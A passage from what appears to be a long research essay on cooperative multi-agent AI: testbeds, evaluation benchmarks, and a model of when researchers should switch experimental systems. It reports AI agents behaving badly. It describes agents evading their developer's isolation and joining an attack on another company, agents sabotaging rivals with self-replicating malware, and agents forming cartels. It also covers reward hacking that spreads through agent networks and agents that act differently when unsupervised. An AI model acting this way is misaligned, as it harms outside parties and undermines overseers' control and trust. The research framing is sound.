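| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Reputation worked worst of the four. It scored 0.321 when models saw a partner's recent record, and 0.227 when they could also see the records of that partner's former partners. Tewolde suggests the extra history was clutter.

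For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. With no mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated. But the simulation changed only how common each model was, not the models themselves. When Piche and colleagues trained models on selfish rewards in repeated games, the models became greedy. The selection results are therefore weak evidence about what further training would do.

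The models also had instructions to pursue their own payoff, so their defection in single games does not show how they would behave otherwise. Tewolde warns that the ranking applies to particular versions of the mechanisms. Reputation might do better, for example, if agents could first agree on what counts as bad behaviour.

Switching from small RL agents to language models made this comparison much easier. Researchers have to build a small RL agent for a particular set of rules, so it is hard to say what would count as the same agent under another set, whereas a language model can read the rules of all four mechanisms. Earlier studies had usually tested one mechanism in one or two dilemmas. Language models were a better tool for this question than small RL agents, and the ideas under test came from economics and game theory. Tewolde and colleagues did cite LOLA for the finding that independent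 learners tend towards defection, alongside Sandholm and Crites's 1996 study of reinforcement learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What language-model researchers overlook

These examples come from people who already knew the older research. Most people who build systems of language-model agents do not belong to that community, and *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that they borrow its vocabulary without its ideas. According to the paper, these developers train language models alone instead of with other agents, and design environments that only language models can use. It also criticises them for having agents take turns and chat in ordinary language, where older systems had independent timing and precise message formats, and for claiming that complex group behaviour has emerged when they have not measured it.

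La Malfa and colleagues supported this by surveying the literature. They found only 22 papers from 2022 to 2025 that explicitly modelled or discussed agents acting on their own schedules, while one public list of papers on language-model agents has more than 1,400 entries. Of more than 60 papers that mentioned emergent behaviour, only a few defined a clear way to measure it. They also cited a study that attributed 37 per cent of failures in such systems to poor coordination or misalignment between agents. The two cooperating models in Camel, a popular system, sometimes swapped roles or got stuck in endless exchanges.

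The surveys are good evidence that the older ideas were neglected, but they do not show how much harm this did. Measuring that would require comparing similar projects that did and did not use those ideas. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that a central program directing the agents is often enough, in which case some of the neglected ideas may be unnecessary. Their surveys also end in 2025, and language-model agents have improved a great deal since.

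Much of what they say researchers have forgotten dates from the 1980s and 1990s, long before Melting Pot, so their paper is only indirect evidence against the investment of 2020 to 2023. It does show that good ideas do not necessarily reach a new technology unaided. Developers started again with plain text despite decades of published work on communication between agents. Tewolde and colleagues found a similar gap in April 2026, when they identified only two benchmarks that concerned multi-agent systems among the hundreds on three popular leaderboards. The cooperative AI community had moved to language models, but had not yet persuaded the wider field to test how these models behave together.

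One proposal by La Malfa and colleagues nonetheless supports the case for the earlier work. They want developers to train language models from the start in situations that call for cooperation and competition. Anyone who tries this will need to know how learning agents lead one another to defect, and experiments with small agents provide some of the best-understood examples.

### Without the testbeds

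Most of the ideas would probably have reached language models without the investment in these environments. Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of programs playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma around 1980, and other theorists had described mediators and conditional payments long before anyone built Clean Up. Tewolde entered the field through a game theory laboratory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* has 44 authors, only three of whom had worked on the founding proposal or the first Melting Pot paper.

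The Concordia contest is the development most likely to have depended on the testbeds, since its organisers took their testing method from Melting Pot. Without Melting Pot, somebody would probably still have tested language models with unfamiliar partners, but a large public contest using mixed-motive scenarios would probably have come later.

The count of eleven in sixteen doesn't show whether the testbeds led researchers to study interacting agents, because nobody knows how many would have done so anyway. Several had worked on the subject for years before 2020, so their interest may have led to the testbeds rather than resulted from them.

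A useful comparison group would be researchers who in 2020 had similar experience, employers and publication records, and were already interested in mixed-motive problems, but who worked on theory or with human subjects instead of building simulated worlds. A second group would be researchers who had the same technical skills but trained agents for games where players share the same interests, such as Hanabi. Someone would then have to classify each researcher's work in 2025 and 2026 without knowing which group the researcher came from.

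The groups would also have to be much larger. Suppose eleven of sixteen testbed researchers and six of sixteen others still studied interacting agents. If the testbeds made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16 per cent of the time.

The foundation could more easily test the effect of its own programmes by following applicants who narrowly won a fellowship and those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should differ little in ability or interest. This would measure the value of fellowships, not of environments, but it would give the first good evidence on whether funding a community changes what people go on to study.

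## Did the environments pose the right problems?

The testbeds would have had limits even if small RL agents had remained the leading kind of AI. A simulated orchard with sixteen players differs greatly from a market or a power grid, and agents that share the orchard well may still behave badly elsewhere. The designers also had to choose which failures to build in, and in most environments the main risk was that a player would refuse to cooperate.

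The Cooperative AI Foundation has since published a criticism of such experiments. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by the foundation's associate director, Cecilia Elena Tilli, argues that another Prisoner's Dilemma experiment is unlikely to help.

### Why cooperating in a simple game proves little

Tilli accepts that the classic games have been useful for illustrating how cooperation fails. She objects to treating cooperative play in them as a sign that agents will cooperate in the real world, for four reasons:

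- Simple scenarios are easy to analyse but hard to generalise from. Complex ones have the opposite fault, because an agent may do badly in them through poor reasoning and not through unwillingness to cooperate.
- Language models react to wording that leaves the underlying game unchanged. They have also probably read about the famous games in training.
- Language models do not pursue goals very consistently. A model that cooperates because it missed a chance to exploit its partner may give researchers false reassurance.
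- A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and a stylised game looks little like the work people give these models.

Tilli was writing about language models, and only part of the argument applies to small RL agents. These agents were not trained on game theory texts and cannot recognise a test. Researchers also know exactly what they learn to maximise, because researchers wrote the reward. But their environments are just as simple, and they can be just as incompetent. In Melting Pot's Coins, agents got good normalised scores without learning to cooperate. The old games therefore suited small RL agents better than they suit language models, but a high score was never strong evidence of how an agent would behave elsewhere.

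The complaint about inconsistent goals has weakened as models have improved. In Malenfant's 2026 experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the payoffs almost exactly.

### Measuring properties instead

Tilli proposes that researchers measure narrower properties of an agent instead of asking whether it cooperates, and separately work out how each property affects what happens when agents interact. Her list has 27 properties in five groups, and the table gives one example from each group.

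| Group | Example of a question to test |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Does the agent mind if others end up better off than it does? |
| Modelling itself and others | Can it tell whom to trust? |
| Communication and commitments | Does it keep a promise when that is costly? |
| Norms | Does it penalise others for breaking an established rule? |
| Strategy | How easily can others exploit it? |

Researchers can test a single property in many tasks, so a quirk of wording in one matters less. They can also make some tasks look less like tests. Tilli does not claim that any of these properties is desirable in itself. For example, an agent that can make believable promises can presumably make believable threats too.

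The proposal is weakest in moving from single agents to groups. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a cost goal that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between them. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. On another task, the same model had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models tested.

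All the agents in a team shared the same goals, so none had a reason to defect. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the program and ignored or explained away dangers they would have dealt with alone. Combining a written safety specification with one agent in charge of safety closed the gap most reliably. A test of each agent's concern for patients would have missed the problem, because the agents had that concern when they worked alone.

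Tilli's later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), allows for this by adding properties that appear only when an agent deals with others. She would still use simulated dilemmas to test researchers' predictions about how agents with certain properties will behave together. These tests also guard against a risk she acknowledges in her approach, that researchers may have omitted or badly defined an important property.

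### What simple games can show

The main defence of simple games is that they isolate causes. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this defence to justify testing language models on two-player, two-choice games in which both players have identical positions. A regulator and a company, for example, differ in power and information as well as facing a dilemma about whether to cooperate. If an agent behaves badly as the company, the cause could be the difference in power, the difference in information or the dilemma. Making the players' positions identical removes the first two and leaves only the dilemma.

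This is a good defence of claims about causes. A simple game can show that a certain incentive is enough to make a certain kind of learner defect, or that a change in the learning rule prevents it. It cannot show how often the same thing happens outside the game, where other causes also operate. It also cannot support a forecast that a particular model will cooperate when it bargains on a company's behalf. That is the inference Tilli rejects, so her criticism is compatible with the defence.

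Tilli's criticism counts mostly against Melting Pot, the larger and more expensive part of the earlier research. Melting Pot's main product was a set of scores that were supposed to measure how well agents cope with strangers in general. The LOLA experiments were about causes, and their simplicity was an advantage.

### The case for larger and more realistic experiments

Some effects may appear only when many agents interact for a long time. This is a reason to put hundreds of language-model agents with tools and lasting memory into something like a real market or workplace, and vary the rules to see what goes wrong. Armies run war games for a similar reason, because a commander's mistakes often depend on details that a formal model leaves out. Such experiments are also more informative than they would have been in 2020, because researchers can now test the systems that companies deploy rather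 than stand-ins.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners adopted much of this view in their $10 million funding call of June 2026. The foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes "toy systems", including repeated matrix games and simple auctions, unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to populations of agents with tools and memory in realistic settings. It also excludes methods for making individual agents more cooperative if they are evaluated only on individuals or pairs. *The Science of Agent Networks*, also from the foundation, invites research on how the properties of individual agents affect the behavior of whole populations, and cites Tilli.

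Under these rules, a new study of small networks in Clean Up would probably not qualify. LOLA in its original form probably wouldn't either, although it led to a method that later worked on language models. The rules are reasonable for a fund concerned with near-term risks, but the field would lose useful research if every funder adopted them.

Realism also has drawbacks. Each run costs more, so researchers can do fewer of them, and a result from three runs of a complicated world is hard to trust. Giving agents internet access makes an experiment more realistic but also more dangerous. When hundreds of agents exchange thousands of messages, no person can read them all, so researchers need other AI systems to work out what happened. Researchers can sensibly use simple games to identify a possible cause, then a few large experiments to check whether it still matters when many other things are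 happening.

### When agents cooperate and nobody wants them to

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents together achieved things they could not have achieved alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for "the collective".

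In the terms of the earlier research, those agents made an individual sacrifice to provide a public good. Clean Up was designed to elicit this behaviour, and the agents would have scored highly on a test of contribution to the group, even though they were cooperating on something their developer had not authorised.

Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrating agent played an important part. If so, training agents to be good teammates may also have made them too willing to adopt a group's goals.

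Agents can also lead one another to misbehave without working together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave language models programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could therefore pass all the tests only by cheating.

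When agents worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed the code that each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33 per cent already cheated, although the record was still empty. He traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

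The effect of seeing another agent cheat was even larger. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. To test the effect of approval, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its recorded status. Nearly all of them copied it when it was marked "accepted", and 68 per cent did when an added note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. Approval therefore encouraged copying, but agents also learned a working method from the cheat.

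Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the round after the first cheat, and 30 per cent did so three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. Warnings from planted honest agents kept the final share of agents cheating down to 12 per cent. In teams, however, most agents ignored a warning if the system had already accepted a cheat.

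Team size had little effect on its own. In a separate experiment with no cheating to copy, 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256, and none of 155 cheated in teams of seven. This finding came from varying one feature at a time, which defenders say is the advantage of simple games.

The results are better evidence of what causes cheating to spread than of how often it spreads in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 80 per cent of the agents were copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the large networks, none of the agents broke the rule on a second problem. Seventy per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen one. But the difference nearly disappeared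 when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Clean Up and Commons Harvest could not have revealed this kind of failure. An agent in these environments can waste a shared resource, but it cannot cheat, because it has no instructions to disobey and no supervisor whose approval it might misread, and reward is the only measure of success.

### Did anyone measure collusion?

Cooperative AI's founders knew that cooperation could be harmful. In their 2020 proposal, Dafoe and colleagues listed collusion as one possible downside, because it can undermine competition that benefits everyone else. Critch had given a similar warning.

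None of the main cooperation testbeds from 2020 to 2023 appears to have had a score that represented people outside the game who would have preferred the agents not to cooperate. Melting Pot's secondary measure, the co-players' rewards, could show when a group did well at the expense of others in the same world, as high-scoring teams tended to do in the 2023 contest, but it did not cover anyone outside the game.

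Small learning agents were quite capable of colluding, and economists had already measured it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them. The researchers measured collusion by

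(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled cooperation in CoopEval in the same way. Two sellers who keep prices high are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether a score near 1 is good depends on whether the cooperation harms people outside the game, such as the sellers' customers. The title of the 2023 proof about Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma uses the word "collude" for behaviour that most cooperation researchers would call a success.

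The testbeds' designers could therefore have measured collusion with the agents they had. For example, they could have added customers who lose when the players cooperate, or an overseer who has told the players to work separately, and reported that party's losses alongside the players' rewards. Leaving this out was a weakness in the choice of problems, unrelated to the later rise of language models. The funders of the 2026 call now ask for tests of whether groups of agents coordinate to resist shutdown or develop secret ways to communicate.

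### Conflicts between agents with different owners

The testbeds were mostly about agents whose interests differ, and the incidents of 2026 do not make that concern obsolete. OpenAI's agents had little reason to fight because they all worked for the same company, and a general way to cheat would have helped all of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* acknowledges that most systems are still teams of agents under one owner, but says that agents with different owners are beginning to share the same digital infrastructure. Conflict between agents is therefore arriving later than the problem the testbeds left out.

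GT-HarmBench is a recent test of how language models handle such conflicts. Cobben and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to match about 1,600 AI risks from a public catalogue to six classic games, write a story for each match and discard poor ones. This left 1,535 scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Fifteen models each played both sides. The table shows how often the two choices gave the highest combined payoff.

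| Game | Scenarios | Average (%) | Range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47 | 2–98 |
| Chicken | 379 | 77 | 36–92 |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57 | 20–85 |
| Coordination | 180 | 80 | 50–92 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47 | 23–68 |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100 | 96–100 |

The models differed most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Claude 4.5 Opus nearly always cooperated with its copy and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. In Battle of the Sexes, the one-shot version of Stastny and colleagues' concert game, the average model did no better than two players choosing at random, who would match half the time. More capable models did not reliably achieve better outcomes.

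Much of Tilli's criticism applies to these results. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the numbers, most models defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The scores therefore partly measure how the researchers presented the choice. However, the models' written reasoning showed almost no sign that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour because of it, though a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

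The risks also match the games only loosely. Risks that involved several parties fitted three of the six games on average, so the same arms race could be a Prisoner's Dilemma in one scenario and a Stag Hunt, which needs a different remedy, in another. The benchmark shows that many models choose badly once somebody has decided which game they are in, but in real conflicts, the hardest thing to know is often which game the parties are in.

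Cobben and colleagues also told six of the models that they had various kinds of help. A trusted mediator that privately recommended a choice to each side worked best, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. But in Chicken, messages and contracts made outcomes worse. Models that had heard the other side would give way often did not give way themselves, and the share of scenarios in which neither side gave way rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts.

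These are single choices in written stories, but agents with conflicting goals have also fought when given real tools. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude agents a shared codebase and told each to convert it to a different programming language. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. Each agent was damaging a resource that all of them needed, as players do in Commons Harvest, and they would presumably have done better by negotiating how to divide the code.

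Conflict and collusion can also occur in the same environment. In Vending-Bench Arena, where AI agents run competing businesses, Claude threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels with them. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without either that training or some business-specific training. Researchers who tested only for threats might have seen the cartels as an improvement.

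## How should researchers choose what to experiment on when AI changes fast?

Cooperation researchers choose both a problem and an experimental system for studying it. The best system can change within a year or two, even when the problem stays the same. A small model of this choice, with invented numbers, helps show when switching systems makes sense.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a researcher can spend the next two years on either small RL agents or language models. Some results will be useful whatever kind of AI people deploy, such as an explanation of why selfish learners defect. Their value is *m*ᵣ for the RL project and *m*ₗ for the language-model project. Other results, such as a ranking of algorithms, are useful only if the agents in the experiment resemble the ones people deploy. Their value is *s*. Let *p* be the chance that small RL agents stay representative in this sense,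 and *q* the chance that current language models are good enough to give informative results. The expected values are then:

- RL work: *m*ᵣ + *ps*
- Language-model work: *m*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*qs*

The language-model project has an extra factor because it can fail in two ways. Language models may not become the agents people deploy, or they may become those agents later but be too weak today for researchers to learn much from them.

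Take *m*ᵣ = 4, *m*ₗ = 3 and *s* = 10. All the numbers here are illustrative, including the chances in this table.

| Case | *p* | *q* | RL work | Language-model work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Later | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 6.4 = 9.4 |

The better choice changes between the two cases even though the research question and the lasting value of each project do not. Foreseeing that language models will take over is also not enough to justify switching. With *p* at 0.2, the researcher already expects this, but RL work remains better until *q* reaches 0.375. In general, the projects are equally good when

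*q* = (*m*ᵣ − *m*ₗ + *ps*) / ((1 − *p*)*s*).

| *p* | *q* needed if *m*ᵣ = 4 | *q* needed if *m*ᵣ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | any |

A lower *m*ᵣ therefore makes the switch come earlier, but it doesn't change the early choice, since RL work would come out ahead by 5 to 4 even with no lasting value. Researchers have to estimate *m*ᵣ separately for each project. For example, the formula that explains defection carried over to language models almost unchanged, but Melting Pot's trained co-players did not.

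### Costs the model leaves out

Learning a new system takes time. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work and how well the new work did. Its main analysis covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents, according to Nature Asia. The further researchers moved, the fewer citations they got and the more trouble they had publishing. This was true even of research on COVID-19, although demand for information raised the impact of pandemic papers in general. People who move far may differ from those who stay, so the move may not cause the whole penalty. The penalty is also presumably smaller for someone who keeps the same question and changes only the agents. Still, subtracting 2 from the value of the language-model project to account for learning time raises the required *q* from 0.375 to 0.625 when *p*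 is 0.2.

Crowding can matter as much. If enough other researchers study language models to halve the value of the project's system-specific results, its lead in the later case shrinks from 3.4 (9.4 against 6) to 0.2 (6.2 against 6).

The model also assumes that one of the two systems will turn out to be representative. If a third kind of agent might be representative instead, 1 − *p* overstates the probability for language models. And the model treats two years as a single commitment, when a researcher could switch after six months. Being able to switch makes early information valuable and favours a small trial over a full move.

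### What Sutton and Hooker would have advised

Two well-known essays published just before cooperative AI was founded are relevant to *p* and *q*. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He also warned that much more computing power becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. This is a reason to expect *p* to fall over time for any agent small enough to be convenient today.

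But Sutton did not say which system to choose. He named search and learning as the methods that keep improving with computation, and both small RL agents and language models learn. His essay counts more clearly against the hand-written rules that won the 2023 Melting Pot contest. He even advised researchers not to build simple ideas about things such as "multiple agents" into AI. The evidence for this advice is mixed. Weis and colleagues got small networks to cooperate just by varying their co-players, but Piche and colleagues' language models became greedy without a term designed specifically for other learners.

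*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a good idea can fail for lack of suitable tools. Researchers had most of the components of deep learning decades before the field accepted it, but ordinary processors were bad at the necessary arithmetic. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Hooker quotes a line from a television comedy, "being too early is the same as being wrong". In the model, being too early means that *q* is too low.

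Her argument also counts against choosing a topic because it is popular. An idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, which now suit language models best. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers anticipate new hardware and develop algorithms for it before it is widely available. That makes sense for people who are able to start early, since they may find lasting ideas before the area gets crowded.

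### How learning from human preferences changed systems

Another line of AI safety research began with small RL agents and moved to language models in 2019. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily define. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by

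P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the clips. A difference of 1 means a 73 per cent chance of preferring the higher-scoring clip. Reinforcement learning then trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, and about an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a robot to do a backflip.

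Christiano wanted to use language models almost immediately. In mid-2017, he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype with an older kind of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team returned to the idea in 2018. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2. Ziegler and his colleagues argued that people often express complex information about values in language, which the simulated environments lacked.

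The comparisons, the reward model and the general training procedure carried over. The game-playing networks and their scores did not, and the researchers used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. They also had to add a penalty to stop the model drifting into nonsense. If *r* is the predicted reward, π the new model's probability of writing a text and ρ the original model's, they maximised

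*r* − β log(π/ρ).

With 5,000 human comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. The training penalised the model for moving too far from the original, and CICERO's planner later used the same kind of penalty to stay close to human play.

Work on language also revealed a failure that had not appeared in the games. Models trained to summarise learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 71 per cent of their output on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news articles. Human judges preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the judges were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Small RL agents had been enough to develop the method, but researchers could find this weakness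 only by applying it to language.

This group switched nearly two years before Melting Pot appeared, but it had an easier task. OpenAI was building GPT-2 itself, and a model can write a summary without acting for 1,000 steps alongside other agents. So *q* depends on the question as well as the model, because a model that is good enough for one question can be useless for another.

The group also made the opposite mistake. In comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method's later name), Christiano said he had expected more ambitious techniques, such as having AI systems debate each other and splitting hard questions into easier ones, to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude" (a factor of roughly 100). He thought the best argument against the impact of this work was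 that researchers could have waited and meanwhile studied methods that worked at a smaller scale.

### State the question without naming the system

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described its aim as removing the need for people to write goal functions. This aim applied equally to training simulated robots and to training models that summarize text, so researchers could change systems and keep the same question. Cooperative AI researchers could similarly ask when selfish training destroys cooperation that would have benefited the agent. The question of which algorithm scores highest in Melting Pot loses most of its interest once people stop deploying agents like the ones being ranked.

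However, a question general enough to outlast any system may be too vague to test. Some important questions also arise only in one system. For example, nobody could have used small networks to study whether an agent behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can address both problems by writing down a general question, a specific experiment, and which result would change their answer to the general question. If no result would change it, they can learn only about that system from the experiment.

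### Put effort into the parts that can move

Suppose one RL project would produce lasting results worth 6 and system-specific results worth 4, while another would produce lasting results worth 2 and system-specific results worth 10. If *p* is the probability that the system-specific results stay useful, the first project has the higher expected value whenever *p* is below two thirds, even though it can be worth at most 10 and the second can be worth 12.

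Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, made a related argument about research on distant risks. Distant problems are hard to understand in detail, so specific technical work on them is often worth more later. Building skills, recruiting people and finding a better direction are worth more early, because the benefits last longer or grow. Ord still saw reasons to do some technical work early, since it can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect, and attract money and recruits. Research that must go through many stages in order may also need an early start. Opponent shaping may have been such a case, because several intermediate methods came between LOLA and the version that worked on language models.

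It is hard to predict what will last. In 2021, the trained co-players looked like the most reusable part of Melting Pot. Designing for portability also has drawbacks. Hooker notes that specialised programming languages make code easier to move between kinds of hardware but limit what programmers can express. An easy check is to sketch how each part of a testbed would work with an agent that reads text and cannot see images. That would have revealed the problem with the co-players before anyone trained hundreds of them, but only to someone who was already thinking about language models.

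### Test the rival system cheaply, more than once

Researchers can use the model to calculate what a test of *q* could be worth. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *q* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. RL work is worth 6, and language-model work is worth either 4.6 or 9.4, an average of 7. Without the test, a researcher should choose language models. Learning the true value of *q* first would let the researcher switch to RL when language-model work is worth only 4.6, which raises the average to 7.7. The test is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than the 0.7 difference.

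*Exploit or Explore?* examines how real structural biology labs divided their resources and uses simulations to estimate that they would have produced substantially less work and received fewer citations if they had not explored. Changing an AI experiment is a different kind of exploration, so this is better evidence for exploring in general than for any particular budget.

The order of the work matters too. If a task takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *P*, −ln(*P*)/*t* is the rate at which it is likely to reveal a failure. A one-week trial with a 40 per cent chance of success has a rate of 0.92 per week. Building a large set of scenarios over 26 weeks, with a 90 per cent chance of success, has a rate of 0.004 per week. If the project needs both to succeed, the trial should come first. Researchers who build a testbed to learn about future agents should therefore check early whether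 any lesson transfers to a different kind of agent.

Cheap tests can badly mislead, however. The 2017 prototype suggested that language models were unsuitable for learning from preferences, but two years later, a test with a better model suggested the opposite. A failed test usually rules out only one version of an idea. Researchers should record why the test failed and repeat it once that obstacle is gone, rather than after every new model release.

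### Decide in advance what would prompt a switch

People get attached to methods they have spent years learning, and Sutton blamed this attachment for some of the field's mistakes. Researchers who write down what would make them switch methods will find it harder to explain away new evidence, although a badly chosen condition can be worse than none.

Suppose researchers had decided in 2021 to switch to language models once an untrained one could play Commons Harvest competently. When Mosquera and colleagues tried this in 2024, their agents still had trouble reasoning about where things were. The rule would have kept researchers on small RL agents for more than a year after ChatGPT, when hardly anyone expected those agents to be representative, because it depended on *q* but not *p*. As *p* falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the *q* needed to justify switching falls from 0.375 to 0.16, so researchers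 should accept much clumsier language models.

A better plan would have used two observations. The first is that companies have begun to sell language-model agents that act for customers, which lowers *p*. The second is that a model reliably changes its choices when the payoffs change, which raises *q*. The first would justify moving some of the budget even if the models still played badly, and both would justify moving most of it. Neither would help with a kind of agent nobody has imagined, so a funder also needs regular reviews by someone with no stake in the existing system.

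### Stop polishing an obsolete system, but keep using it

Once small RL agents are no longer representative, adding scenarios, raising scores and speeding up the simulator mostly improve results that have lost their value, but work on general causes can continue. In the model, setting *p* to zero removes *ps* and leaves *m*ᵣ.

Most researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and the field would have lost a great deal if everyone had given up on them. That is a strong reason not to drop a system completely. Small RL agents are also still useful for quickly trying out ideas that would take days to test on a language model, as the 2024 work on Advantage Alignment showed. Researchers who keep using them should plan from the start to check their results on a current system, and should not put much effort into making the old one more elaborate.

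### Benchmarks built around today's agents

Language-model experiments can go out of date even faster. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and measured how far the models in each paper trailed the best public model at the time of testing, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. However, the study had to estimate most of the testing dates, and the median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index. Despite the gap, about half of the abstracts described their conclusions as being about "AI" in general.

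*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured how old the newest model named in each medical study was when the study was published. The average age rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026. Researchers did adopt newer models over this period, and the average would have reached almost 33 months if they had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023.

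Testing every new model would be expensive. Adding one model to OpenSocialJax with the original design of two games and three seeds would take six episodes, or up to 60,000 model calls. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) argues that researchers often don't need to rerun a full study after each release and should update particular claims instead. He proposes that rankings and claims that AI cannot do something go out of date fastest, while patterns of error may last longer, and findings about how people and institutions use AI often last longer still. He has not tested this classification, but it fits the history of Melting Pot, whose scores went out of date sooner than its explanations.

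An older set of environments shows what can stay useful in a benchmark as AI changes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced small worlds for testing whether RL agents behave safely, leaving out problems with several agents. It presented them as minimal checks, since an algorithm that fails in a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. In one world, an agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden square. It loses 30 points for doing so if a supervisor is present. If the supervisor is absent, the agent sees a score of 47 for the shortcut, but a hidden score that represents the designer's wishes is only 17. The safe route gives 41 on both scores.

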